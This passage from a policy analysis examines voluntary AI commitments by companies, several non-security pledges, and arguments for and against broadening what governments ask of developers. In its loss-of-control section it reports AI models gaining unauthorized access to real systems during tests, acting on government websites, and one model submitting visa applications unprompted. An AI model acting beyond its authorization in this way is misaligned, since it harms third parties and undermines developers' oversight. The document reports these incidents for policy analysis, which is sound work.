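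Companies still sometimes hold back a model, as OpenAI did when it halted a rollout in September 2026. But they have become unwilling to promise in advance that they will stop regardless of what their competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

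The weakened promises all concerned the severe risks that governments had chosen to concentrate on, which is further evidence against assuming that a narrow list is safe. Research on bias costs so little that a company has no need to withdraw a promise to do it. But a company that keeps a promise to stop building its main product could lose its place in the market, so that promise is fragile whatever risk it addresses. If competition is the reason companies weaken their promises, governments could help by getting all the main developers to accept the same terms at once, which no company can arrange alone.

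### What would companies have done anyway?

None of this evidence shows whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that red-teams its models may do so because it promised to, because its customers expect it, or because a dangerous product would embarrass it. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate these motives. They suggested that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, though a company would have strong reason to exaggerate.

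Nine is a rough upper limit on the number of company frameworks that the Seoul commitments produced. Twelve companies have published one, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit. The other nine had other reasons to write one, since the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, both now lead large developers to produce frameworks. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The fines give the framework some force, but they also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep its wording loose.

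Researchers have studied the same problem for much longer in environmental policy. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer for its 33/50 program, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Industry reached the second target a year early, which appeared to show that voluntary commitments could work well.

Later studies disagreed about how much of the decline the program caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), found that taking part had led chemical companies to cut their releases significantly. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), concluded that the decline mostly continued a trend that had begun before the program. The baseline year was three years before the EPA asked anyone to join,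 so some of the reductions that counted toward the target happened before any company had made a commitment.

Economists could argue about 33/50 in this detail because federal law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined the program. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies. Even with better data, researchers would have hardly any similar non-signatories to compare with the signatories, because nearly all the leading American developers signed the 2023 or 2024 commitments.

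## What have pledges outside national security achieved?

Since 2024, leading AI companies have signed several pledges on subjects far from weapons and hacking. Five of them come closest to testing whether voluntary commitments can extend beyond national security. Four deal with sexual images, elections, AI lessons in schools and electricity bills. The fifth, made in India, deals with how people use AI and how well it works in different languages. The electricity pledge could cost its signatories billions of dollars, which shows that companies will sign pledges outside national security even when they could be expensive. It is much harder to establish whether any of the five has reduced harm.

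### Sexual images made without consent

The White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (May 2024) called on payment processors, app stores and other businesses to help stop the abuse. The term covers intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and sexual images of children. On 12 September, the White House (2024) announced three promises aimed at the AI models that can produce such images.

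Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to source their training data responsibly and keep abusive images out of it, to test their models repeatedly to stop them from producing such images, and to remove nude images from training data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gathers web pages others use to train models, made only the first of these pledges.

Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 pledge, note that these commitments adopt some of their recommendations. The clearest example is their advice to fit each promise to the company's role, as the White House did for Common Crawl. The wording is also more precise than the 2023 phrase "protecting children", since an engineer could turn "remove nude images from the training data" into a task.

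But of the three promises, the companies qualified only the one that would probably burden them most. They agreed to remove nude images only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Keeping that promise means filtering huge collections of pictures, and the resulting model may draw human bodies less well.

The White House set no date for companies to report back and appointed nobody to check whether they kept their promises. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told The 19th (2024) that voluntary commitments can let companies choose the standards by which they are later judged. Outsiders can check some things, such as whether an image generator refuses a request for a nude picture of an adult, but they can't inspect the training data, which two of the three promises concern.

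The only large figure in the announcement, Meta's removal of about 63,000 Instagram accounts used to attempt sexual blackmail for money, is unrelated to these promises. Meta removed the accounts in July, and neither Meta nor Google signed any of the three promises. The signatories did not have to publish a comparable figure about their models, and the officials who had obtained the promises left office four months after the announcement.

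A parallel effort on child sexual abuse material had a better plan for checking whether companies kept their pledges. In April 2024 the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published "Safety by Design" principles for generative AI, which many companies agreed to follow. Thorn planned to publish reports on what the companies did. The White House welcomed this arrangement in its September announcement but did not copy it.

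### Fake candidates and false voting information

The elections pledge came from the industry, not a government request, so it isn't a voluntary commitment in the strict sense. It is still useful here because outsiders have examined how the companies acted on it more closely than they have for any of the other four pledges.

Twenty companies signed the accord on 16 February 2024, according to PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number of signatories later rose to 27 and included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written text, or models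 meant for research or mainly for business customers.

The companies were less precise about what they would do. They promised to work "toward attaching" machine-readable labels to realistic AI content, and to seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms and "to appropriately address" whatever they found. If a platform tried a detector, found it worked badly, and left a fake video of a candidate online, it could reasonably argue that it had kept its word.

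A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The review draws on three occasions when companies could report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates that September, and the Brennan Center sent its own questions in December. About 85% answered the senator, but fewer than half responded on each of the other two occasions. Those that responded addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times.

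A senator on the intelligence committee evidently got more answers than a website or a nonprofit. He had no power to fine anyone under the accord, but companies have other reasons to keep on good terms with him. His letter also came first, so some companies may have felt they had already answered when the later requests came.

These figures measure how well companies reported, which may differ from how well they behaved. According to the Brennan Center's methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers accepted companies' claims without verifying them. About two-thirds of the "commitment not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report. Google got only partial credit for public education when it wrote vaguely about supporting media literacy, but full credit for the same conduct when it told Warner about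 €25 million for educational programs and about its election information panels.

The elections also don't show whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. That may be because the accord helped, or because the danger was smaller than people feared. There were still robocalls that faked candidates' voices, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the accord.

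The commitments ran only "through 2024", so they expired almost two years before the 2026 midterms. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticized their lack of concrete benchmarks and saw the end of the term as a chance to build something more lasting. The Brennan Center suggested that signatories to any future accord pay into a common audit fund overseen by a board of independent experts, which would keep companies from choosing their own auditors.

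### AI lessons in schools

In June 2025 the Trump administration announced a pledge on AI education, with 67 signatories by K-12 Dive's count. They agreed to make resources available to young people and teachers over the next four years. Under the White House (2025) wording, those resources could be grants, teaching materials, technology, teacher training, workforce programs "and/or" expert advice, so either giving schools $100 million or posting a worksheet would count.

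Signing was therefore easy, and about 200 organizations had signed by September. The signatories listed in the White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) include AI developers such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but also the Mason Contractors Association of America. Some signatories have since described what they would contribute. In *Investing in AI Education*, NetChoice, a technology trade association, mentions collecting resources from member companies and writing materials on AI tools and safety. In the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025), officials welcomed offers of free AI training for students, teachers and parents.

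The signatories' offers are real, but outsiders can't total them because the signatories didn't agree to report their spending or the number of students they reach. The White House has since changed "AI" to "SI" in the title of its page, but the list of signatories is still dated 8 September 2025.

The education pledge is also a weak test of extending commitments beyond national security. It is about spreading AI rather than addressing a harm from it, and developers may gain customers by giving schools free tools. It mostly confirms that companies will sign a broad promise that suits their business.

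### Electricity bills

Data centers need so much power that utilities have to build new plants and lines for them. In January 2026, three Democratic senators said technology companies had promised to "pay their fair share" of the cost of this construction but had not explained how (Axios, *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises*, 2026). Two months later, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a more specific pledge at the White House.

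Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to build or buy the new power their data centers need and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to deliver it. They also agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. They promise to hire and train local people and, where possible, to make their backup generators available when power runs short. President Trump's proclamation calls the pledge a guarantee that data centers won't raise household electricity costs.

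*The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) explains the two problems behind these terms. Unless regulators create new rate structures, utilities will spread the cost of the new plants and lines across all their customers, including households. Separate rates address this problem. Payment regardless of use addresses the risk that those customers will have to pay for unneeded equipment if a data center closes early or never opens.

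The companies can't keep the whole pledge alone. State utility commissions decide what households pay, and the utility FirstEnergy has argued that current federal rules can stop a company from covering its own grid costs even if it wants to, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s data centre power pledge draws scepticism from energy experts*. The pledge also has no cost figures, deadlines, reporting requirement or penalty.

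Trump tried to solve part of this problem in July by bringing in more of the parties involved. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed. The White House now counts more than 300 organizations in four groups: governors, AI companies, utilities and data center developers. The groups do not include state utility commissions, which make the final decision on household rates.

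Virginia already had an enforceable version of the same idea. In November 2025, four months before the pledge, its regulator created a separate class for customers that demand at least 25 megawatts. They must pay at least 85% of the transmission and distribution costs they contract for and 60% of the generation costs, even if they don't use the power. They must also sign contracts of at least 14 years and put up collateral.

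If a data center in Virginia reserved power that cost $10 million a year to deliver and $20 million to generate, and then used none of it, the state's rule would require the owner to pay at least $20.5 million. Under the companies' pledge, the owner should pay the full $30 million, but the owner would legally owe only the amount the state requires.

So far the pledge's clearest effects are political, because officials can point to something the companies have already said they would do. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, said he wanted to put the pledge "into statute". The House passed a bill on 16 September, although analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterms. In North Carolina,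 the governor and attorney general asked Duke Energy, which had signed the pledge, to turn it into enforceable protections (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*).

The pledge doesn't deserve all the credit. Klaus and MacCarthy found that only parts of it had become state law or regulation, and only in some states. Virginia's rule came before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which works on energy regulation, considers the pledge a useful signpost, but one that does not directly change any state or federal policy.

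There is no good evidence yet on whether pledges have lowered household bills. Trump said bills would "actually come down", but Boak and Daly thought it unclear whether consumers would see genuine savings. The White House claims that the pledge protects 263 million Americans, but this is an estimate of how many people it covers, not how many have saved money. Louisiana forecasts that its deal with Meta will save customers $2.6 billion over 15 years.

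One reason companies signed such an expensive pledge is that refusing could have cost them even more. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, worth about $156 billion, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. (Their employer or publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.) A company that can't get permission to build has a strong reason to offer its neighbors something. The Next Web reported that, according to consumer groups, some signatories have also fought state rules that would force them to keep their promises, so they may have seen a voluntary pledge as the milder option.

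### Usage data and languages in India

On 19 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, the Indian government announced two commitments from AI companies. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

Under the first commitment, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), companies agreed to analyze and publish anonymized, aggregated data on how people use AI. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes a looser duty to work toward generating evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. A company that showed its figures privately to a ministry would satisfy IANS's version but not Fortune's.

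The second commitment is to test models in more languages and cultural settings. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may do worse in Tamil, and a developer that tests only in English won't find out. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the requirement clear and the first of its kind, though not binding.

Companies may choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. That makes it easier for a small Indian developer and a large American one to sign the same text, but one company could test two languages and another twenty, using methods too different for their results to be compared.

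Under both commitments, developers agree to provide information, not to make their products safer. This should take little effort, since they already hold the usage data and can run the tests themselves. But a government that wants to act on jobs or on unequal performance needs this kind of information first, and much of it can come only from the companies.

### Children and jobs

Two of the five pledges concern children, but neither covers the chatbot conversations that worry many parents. One covers children as possible victims of sexual image abuse, and the other covers them as students. A developer could keep both pledges without changing how its chatbot responds to a distressed 13-year-old.

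Three of the pledges address jobs. The education signatories may offer workforce training, the electricity signatories promise to hire near their data centers, and the India signatories agree to help study the effects of AI on work. None of the three commits a developer to help a bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with the developer's product. Usage data might show that many people do their accounts with a chatbot, but it would not show whether their employers have stopped hiring.

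### Comparing the five pledges

The table compares the pledges by how specific they were, whether outsiders could check them and how much they cost the companies. The cost ratings are estimates, because the companies have not published what they spent to comply.

| Pledge | Specific? | Could outsiders check? | Costly? | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images, 2024 | Mostly, with an exception for nude images in training data | Partly, by testing what models produce | Low to moderate | No measured change |
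| Elections, 2024 | The harm was; the actions weren't | Partly, through companies' own reports | Low to moderate | Progress reports of uneven quality |
| Education, 2025 | No | Hardly | Low; may bring in customers | Offers of free training and materials |
| Electricity, 2026 | Mostly, but without figures or dates | Partly, through state regulators' records | High | A House bill and pressure on utilities; no measured savings |
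| India, 2026 | Partly; methods left open | Yes, for whatever companies publish | Low | No measured change |

Precise wording alone did not produce visible results. The promises on sexual images are among the most specific of the five, yet they left less evidence than the loosely worded elections accord. The accord left more because Senator Warner and a nonprofit kept asking the companies what they had done. This suggests a government could learn a lot from even a vague pledge if it followed up, though a clearer accord would have let Warner ask better questions.

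However, pledges that can be checked have more visible results partly because outsiders can't see whether an uncheckable pledge has worked. The companies that promised to clean up their training data may have prevented a great deal of abuse without anyone being able to measure it. The elections accord is better documented but not necessarily more effective.

The electricity pledge's high cost also gave many other people, including households, utilities and state officials, a financial interest in whether companies kept their word, and some of them then pushed for binding rules. Hardly anyone loses money if a company contributes too little to AI lessons. But data centers were also much more politically contentious than AI lessons, and officials might have pushed for the same rules without any pledge.

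Five cases are too few to separate these influences. Even if each of the three features were a simple yes or no, there would be eight possible combinations. The pledges also differ in age, in who asked for them and in the harm they address. Like the 2023 pledge, they lack a good comparison group of non-signatories.

Electricity offers the best chance of a proper test because regulators record rates and grid charges whether or not a company has signed a pledge. Researchers had the same advantage with the 33/50 program. In the latest auction held by PJM, the largest US grid operator, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges for securing future power supplies, according to PJM's independent monitor. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley have asked the government's energy statistics agency to collect annual data on data centers' power use, which Warren's office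 (2026) argued would help ensure that companies keep their promises to pay. With those figures, researchers could compare bills in places where data centers cover the costs they create with bills in places where they don't.

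## What is the case for widening what governments ask?

The electricity pledge showed that companies will sign commitments outside national security, even expensive ones, but that doesn't settle whether governments should ask for more. There are four main arguments that they should, and each supports a different request. For example, the view that loss of control belongs beside cyberattack and weapons is not by itself a reason to want a pledge on jobs.

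### Is loss of control a national security risk?

A government that limits its requests to national security risks should be able to explain why it includes one danger and not another. This is hardest to do for loss of control. The White House's June 2026 order directs officials to measure only "advanced cyber capabilities" when they decide which models to review. Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That wording describes a person using AI to commit a crime, and it fits poorly when a model breaks into a computer without being asked to.

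ARI, which wants strict federal rules, and OpenAI, which those rules would bind, both count loss of control as a security risk. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* names three areas with a clear "national security nexus": cybersecurity, CBRN and explosive threats, and loss of control. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also groups loss of control with cyber and CBRN threats among the most severe risks. Both organizations were describing what a federal law should cover, but if they are right to classify loss of control this way, the classification applies to voluntary requests too.

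The question became less theoretical on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By the end of September Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

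More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models taking actions they should not have taken on real websites, some of them run by federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior much less serious than in the earlier incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one test model sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed.

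If an AI model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital has much the same problem whether a criminal directed the model or it acted on its own. The best reason to call the boundary between these cases arbitrary is that both can do the same damage to the same victim.

The White House seems to have reached a similar view. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose such incidents and fix the causes. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced it to the visa applications. The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Four months earlier, Trump had signed an order that considered only hacking ability.

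The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But according to Aydogan, its statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement. A demand with no stated penalty works much like a voluntary commitment.

The September accord partly covers this, since its signatories promised to watch for misaligned behavior and unintended access to outside systems. Adding loss of control to the government's own testing would go further, because CAISI would have to examine what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave, as well as what it can do on request. It might also have to look at models that never go on sale. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants the NSA to consider such internal models when it applies its threshold (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS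 Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*). His colleague Theo Bearman wants the threshold to reflect CBRN capabilities and a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own.

There are two good objections to widening what governments ask. The first is that nobody yet knows how to measure loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed OpenAI's proposal, objected that it relies on metrics that do not exist. The second is that cyber risks were "more immediate", which was the Atlantic Council's reason for defending the order's narrow focus in June. The incidents have weakened the second objection, but the measurement problem remains. It is a much bigger obstacle to testing than to reporting, because a company doesn't need a metric to tell the government that its model entered a system without authorization.

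The other reply is that the argument supports adding only loss of control. Like core security risks such as cyberattack, loss of control could do great damage at once, and developers can act on it directly. Copyright and electricity bills have neither feature, so the argument does not justify adding them.

ARI's own proposals suggest that stopping at one might be difficult. Soon after naming three security areas, the group published a detailed blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), with five. The additions are harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns directed by foreign states, and AI systems that automate AI research. Under the blueprint, regulators could add more areas later but could not remove any on their own authority. The list is longer because the blueprint uses a looser test, which covers risks to public safety as well as national security.

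Even so, ARI limited its list to areas that developers can already test for, and left out bias, jobs and children's safety. On this evidence, the boundary argument makes a good case for adding loss of control, with reporting now and testing as the methods improve. The case for adding election manipulation is weaker and applies mostly where a foreign government is behind it.

### Harm to users and workers

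Many people, including Aidan Gomez of Cohere, think governments should consider the harms AI is causing now as well as the worst it could cause. A government that ranks risks only by their worst possible outcome will always put a pandemic above a harmful conversation with a chatbot. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the June order leaves out "any mention of privacy, civil liberties, or public safety". Her main examples are the mass collection of personal information to train models and the profiling those models make possible.

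People who emphasize present harms and people who emphasize frontier risks are mostly different people. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI governance from the second half of 2026 and found that relatively few people signed more than one. A letter on human rights, with 84 signatories mainly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of the "global majority", raised concerns about social and economic inequality. (Pielemeier's organization helped lead the project behind this letter.) A letter from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies was mostly about the pace of development, and the other two were about independent evaluation. All four called for independent oversight, but only the human rights letter gives much support to a longer list of harms.

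In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had recently put its weekly users at about 800 million, so the estimate implies around 1.2 million people a week.

This number indicates how often people use ChatGPT in situations where a bad answer could be dangerous. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused their crises. Any service with 800 million users will have many people in crisis among them, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they had nobody else to ask. For a commitment, the frequency may matter more than the cause, because the developer decides how the model responds.

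Developers can also test those responses. In the same post, OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as the company intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company wrote and graded the test itself, and a simulated exchange can miss what happens to a teenager over several months. Still, a government could ask every developer to run a similar test before release, publish the result and fix the worst failures.

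Governments would find it much harder to turn harm to workers into a request to developers. Even if office employment had clearly fallen since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could have caused the fall. National figures also can't isolate the effect of any single developer's model.

The best objection to the whole argument is that a pledge may not be able to reduce a harm, even a large one. If economists proved that AI had caused accounting firms to stop hiring trainees, a developer still couldn't make those firms hire them. But a developer can, on its own, change how its chatbot responds to someone who describes a suicide plan.

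A large harm is a reason to look for a remedy, but the remedy may have to come from employers, schools or Congress rather than developers. The case for wider commitments is strong on children's safety and mental health, where it supports asking developers to test and change their products. It also has some force on privacy, because developers choose what data they collect and keep. On jobs, it supports at most a request for better information.

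### Information that only developers hold

Only OpenAI could have produced the estimate about suicidal planning. Hospitals record emergency visits and schools record absences, but neither sees the conversations. Similarly, payroll records can show that a firm stopped hiring junior analysts, but only the developer knows whether the firm's senior analysts now give that work to a model.

Developers accept a version of this argument for some frontier risks. OpenAI concedes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. ARI wants a law requiring developers to report on it to the government every quarter, using figures that an auditor could check, and to disclose major changes within four business days. A government could ask for similar reporting on social harms without waiting for a law, as India did in February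 when it got companies to agree to publish data on how people use AI.

A reporting commitment is easier for everyone than a commitment to fix the problem, because the developer only has to count something and share the count. It doesn't require a threshold, secret government knowledge or agreement about what causes the harm, so it avoids several of the requirements that make jobs and mental health difficult subjects for testing agreements.

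Developers would have to report the count regularly for it to be much use. One estimate from October 2025 shows roughly how many people were in distress that month. If every large developer reported the same measure each quarter, along with how often its model responded properly, researchers could compare companies and see whether better responses followed a new safeguard. For jobs, a developer might report how much of its business use involves bookkeeping or customer service, and economists could compare those figures with hiring records for the same occupations. That still wouldn't prove that AI caused changes in hiring, but it would be a large improvement on employment figures alone.

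Privacy is the most obvious difficulty. A company has to scan users' conversations to count those about suicide, and people who know this may stop confiding in the product or move to one that offers no help. To report separate figures for teenagers, the company must know which users are teenagers, which usually means collecting more data about everyone. Publishing only totals helps protect privacy, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person.

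Who receives the data also matters. Hickok is already uneasy that an intelligence agency gets early access to systems trained on information about ordinary citizens. She would presumably be more uneasy if that agency also received reports on their mental health. A statistics or public health agency would be a more natural recipient.

Selective disclosure may be the harder problem. The company chooses what to count, how to define it and when to publish. OpenAI released its estimate in a post about how much its model had improved, which was reasonable and also good public relations. How much a company discloses can also depend on the audience. Google described its election work to a senator in far more detail than it did elsewhere.

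Voluntary reporting can even put the companies that investigate most thoroughly at a disadvantage. Anthropic investigated its models, published what it found in October and was named in headlines about a new federal mandate. A competitor that had never looked would have had nothing to report. The same would happen with mental health if one company counted affected users carefully and another used a definition so narrow that it found almost none. A government could reduce this problem by asking all the main developers for the same measure on the same date and having an outsider check the method, but that would demand much more of developers than simply sharing their data.

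Officials might also keep the results to themselves. Hickok writes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. ARI addresses this by pairing confidential filings with an annual public report that combines all the companies' figures. Without a report of this kind, voters and most researchers would learn nothing from the new commitment.

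Despite these problems, the data argument applies to more issues than the others do. It supports reporting on children's safety, jobs, bias and manipulation, and perhaps on copyright, since only the developer knows exactly what it trained on. It is weakest for electricity, because utilities and grid operators already hold most of the records. But it supports only reporting, so someone who wants a developer to change its product needs a separate argument, though the reported data might help them make it.

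### Pledges as a trial run for law

Voluntary commitments are quicker to arrange than laws. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Trump signed his order on 2 June, and the framework for testing such models was ready two months later. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from first proposal to entry into force. In Congress, lawmakers have introduced several bills on the national security problems that frontier models pose, but none has yet led to real accountability for the companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If a harm is happening now, getting an imperfect commitment this winter may be more useful than waiting until 2029 for a good law.

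Besides being quick, a pledge lets companies try different methods before lawmakers require one. OpenAI counts the White House commitments and the CAISI tests among the building blocks of a future federal framework, and the September accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law.

There is some evidence that voluntary commitments shape later legislation. Earlier pledges by China's AI alliance fed into binding rules, and the electricity pledge gave the House something to write into a bill. Legislators can also learn from the failures of the 2023 commitments. For example, the study by Wang and colleagues gives them reason not to copy the phrase "protecting children" into a statute.

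But lawmakers can learn from a pledge only if they can see what happened. The government has kept the text of the August framework secret, so a member of Congress would struggle to find out what the companies agreed to do. The pledge on sexual images has a public text but no published results. Companies may have learned a great deal from both about what works, but hardly any of it has reached lawmakers.

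The more serious objection is that a pledge can remove the pressure to legislate. A company that expects a law has good reason to sign something milder first, after which politicians who joined its chief executive at the signing ceremony have less reason to keep pushing for the law. Trump presented the accord as a substitute for new rules, and Duball took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already described Congress as "missing in action" and argued that testing and sharing information about threats would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

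It is hard to know how often this happens. Congress had passed no general AI law before the accord either, so the accord can't be the main cause of its inaction. Canada never passed the law that was supposed to follow its voluntary code, but that was because an election stopped the bill. The electricity pledge seems to have encouraged legislation, perhaps because households see their power bills every month and complain. A pledge on bias would have no similar group of people watching it.

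An end date might help by forcing everyone to decide what comes next, but the election accord had one and simply expired. A better safeguard would be to agree at the start on what the companies will publish, and to have a congressional committee ask for it, much as Senator Warner did with the accord.

Trial runs make most sense where lawmakers don't yet know what to require, as with loss of control, manipulation and the long-term effects of companion chatbots. On these subjects, a government could ask companies to test different methods, or try different safeguards in their products, and publish what they learn. The argument is weaker where legislators have already started work. States are passing laws on chatbots, Virginia has a detailed rule on data centers, and OpenAI itself would leave youth protection to the states. Governments would learn less from a new federal pledge on those subjects,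 and companies could cite it when asking a state legislature to wait.

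## What is the case against widening it?

A person can believe that chatbots harm some teenagers and still not want the White House to ask developers for a promise about it. The government may lack the staff to check whether developers keep the promise. Officials may use the request to influence what models say. A new president may reverse the policy. The largest developers may help write terms that smaller rivals can't meet. Some of these worries apply to the existing security commitments too.

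### What each new subject would take from testing

CAISI is already small for its job. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the year's total at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund.

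CAISI probably has about 30 staff. The Star put Britain's AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the funding gap at eight to one, probably because it leaves out the loan.

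These figures allow a rough estimate of what a new subject would cost. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the center about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses. If testing chatbots for harm to children took a team of five, the team would cost about $2.3 million with IFP's allowances for overhead, contractors and computing. That is 15% of the center's money, and the team would use about a sixth of its staff. Three such teams, for child safety, bias and jobs, would take half the staff. Five people is a guess, but a much smaller team would struggle to test models from the five developers that have signed agreements.

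Widening the commitments would leave the government with fewer security tests. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST expects CAISI to publish four evaluations of frontier models in 2027 on its base budget of $11 million, or eight if Congress adds the $16 million NIST wants. If output falls in proportion to staff, one new team would reduce the published total by two-thirds of an evaluation a year, and three teams would reduce it by two. Published reports are a poor measure of the loss, though, because the center doesn't publish most of its evaluations.

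The center's testers couldn't easily switch subjects either. The 34 new positions in NIST's request include five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, but no psychologist or economist. Hiring is also slow. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. NIST plans to pay its new evaluation scientists about $144,000 to $169,000.

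CAISI already seems stretched. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that were too sensitive to publish. But the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also says that CAISI lacks the resources and authority to evaluate the most advanced threats independently.

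Voluntary testing also depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute can't compel companies to share models, and say that its early access has been under threat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to be insufficient as transparency becomes more costly for companies. Each new subject added to the commitments increases that cost. A developer that welcomes official help in testing for nerve agent risks may be less happy for officials to study how long teenagers talk to its main product.

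Longer lists can also lead to vaguer promises, such as those on privacy and children in the 2023 pledge. But the 2024 promises on sexual images were fairly precise, even though they were outside national security.

The organizations that document CAISI's weakness mostly want Congress to fix it, not to keep the list of risks short. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. A team of five would take less than 3% of that budget. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, though his bill provides $20 million. Dilution is therefore a serious objection now, but it would be a weak one if CAISI grew to the size its supporters want.

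Another answer is to give new subjects to other agencies. IFP already expects the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security to help develop weapons tests. The Federal Trade Commission knows more about consumer products than CAISI does, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would be well suited to handle data on jobs. Agencies could also pay CAISI to run tests for them, which IFP considers useful but piecemeal. But dividing subjects among agencies would require developers to deal with several of them, and each agency with access to an unreleased model would increase the risk of a leak.

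### When does a request become coercion?

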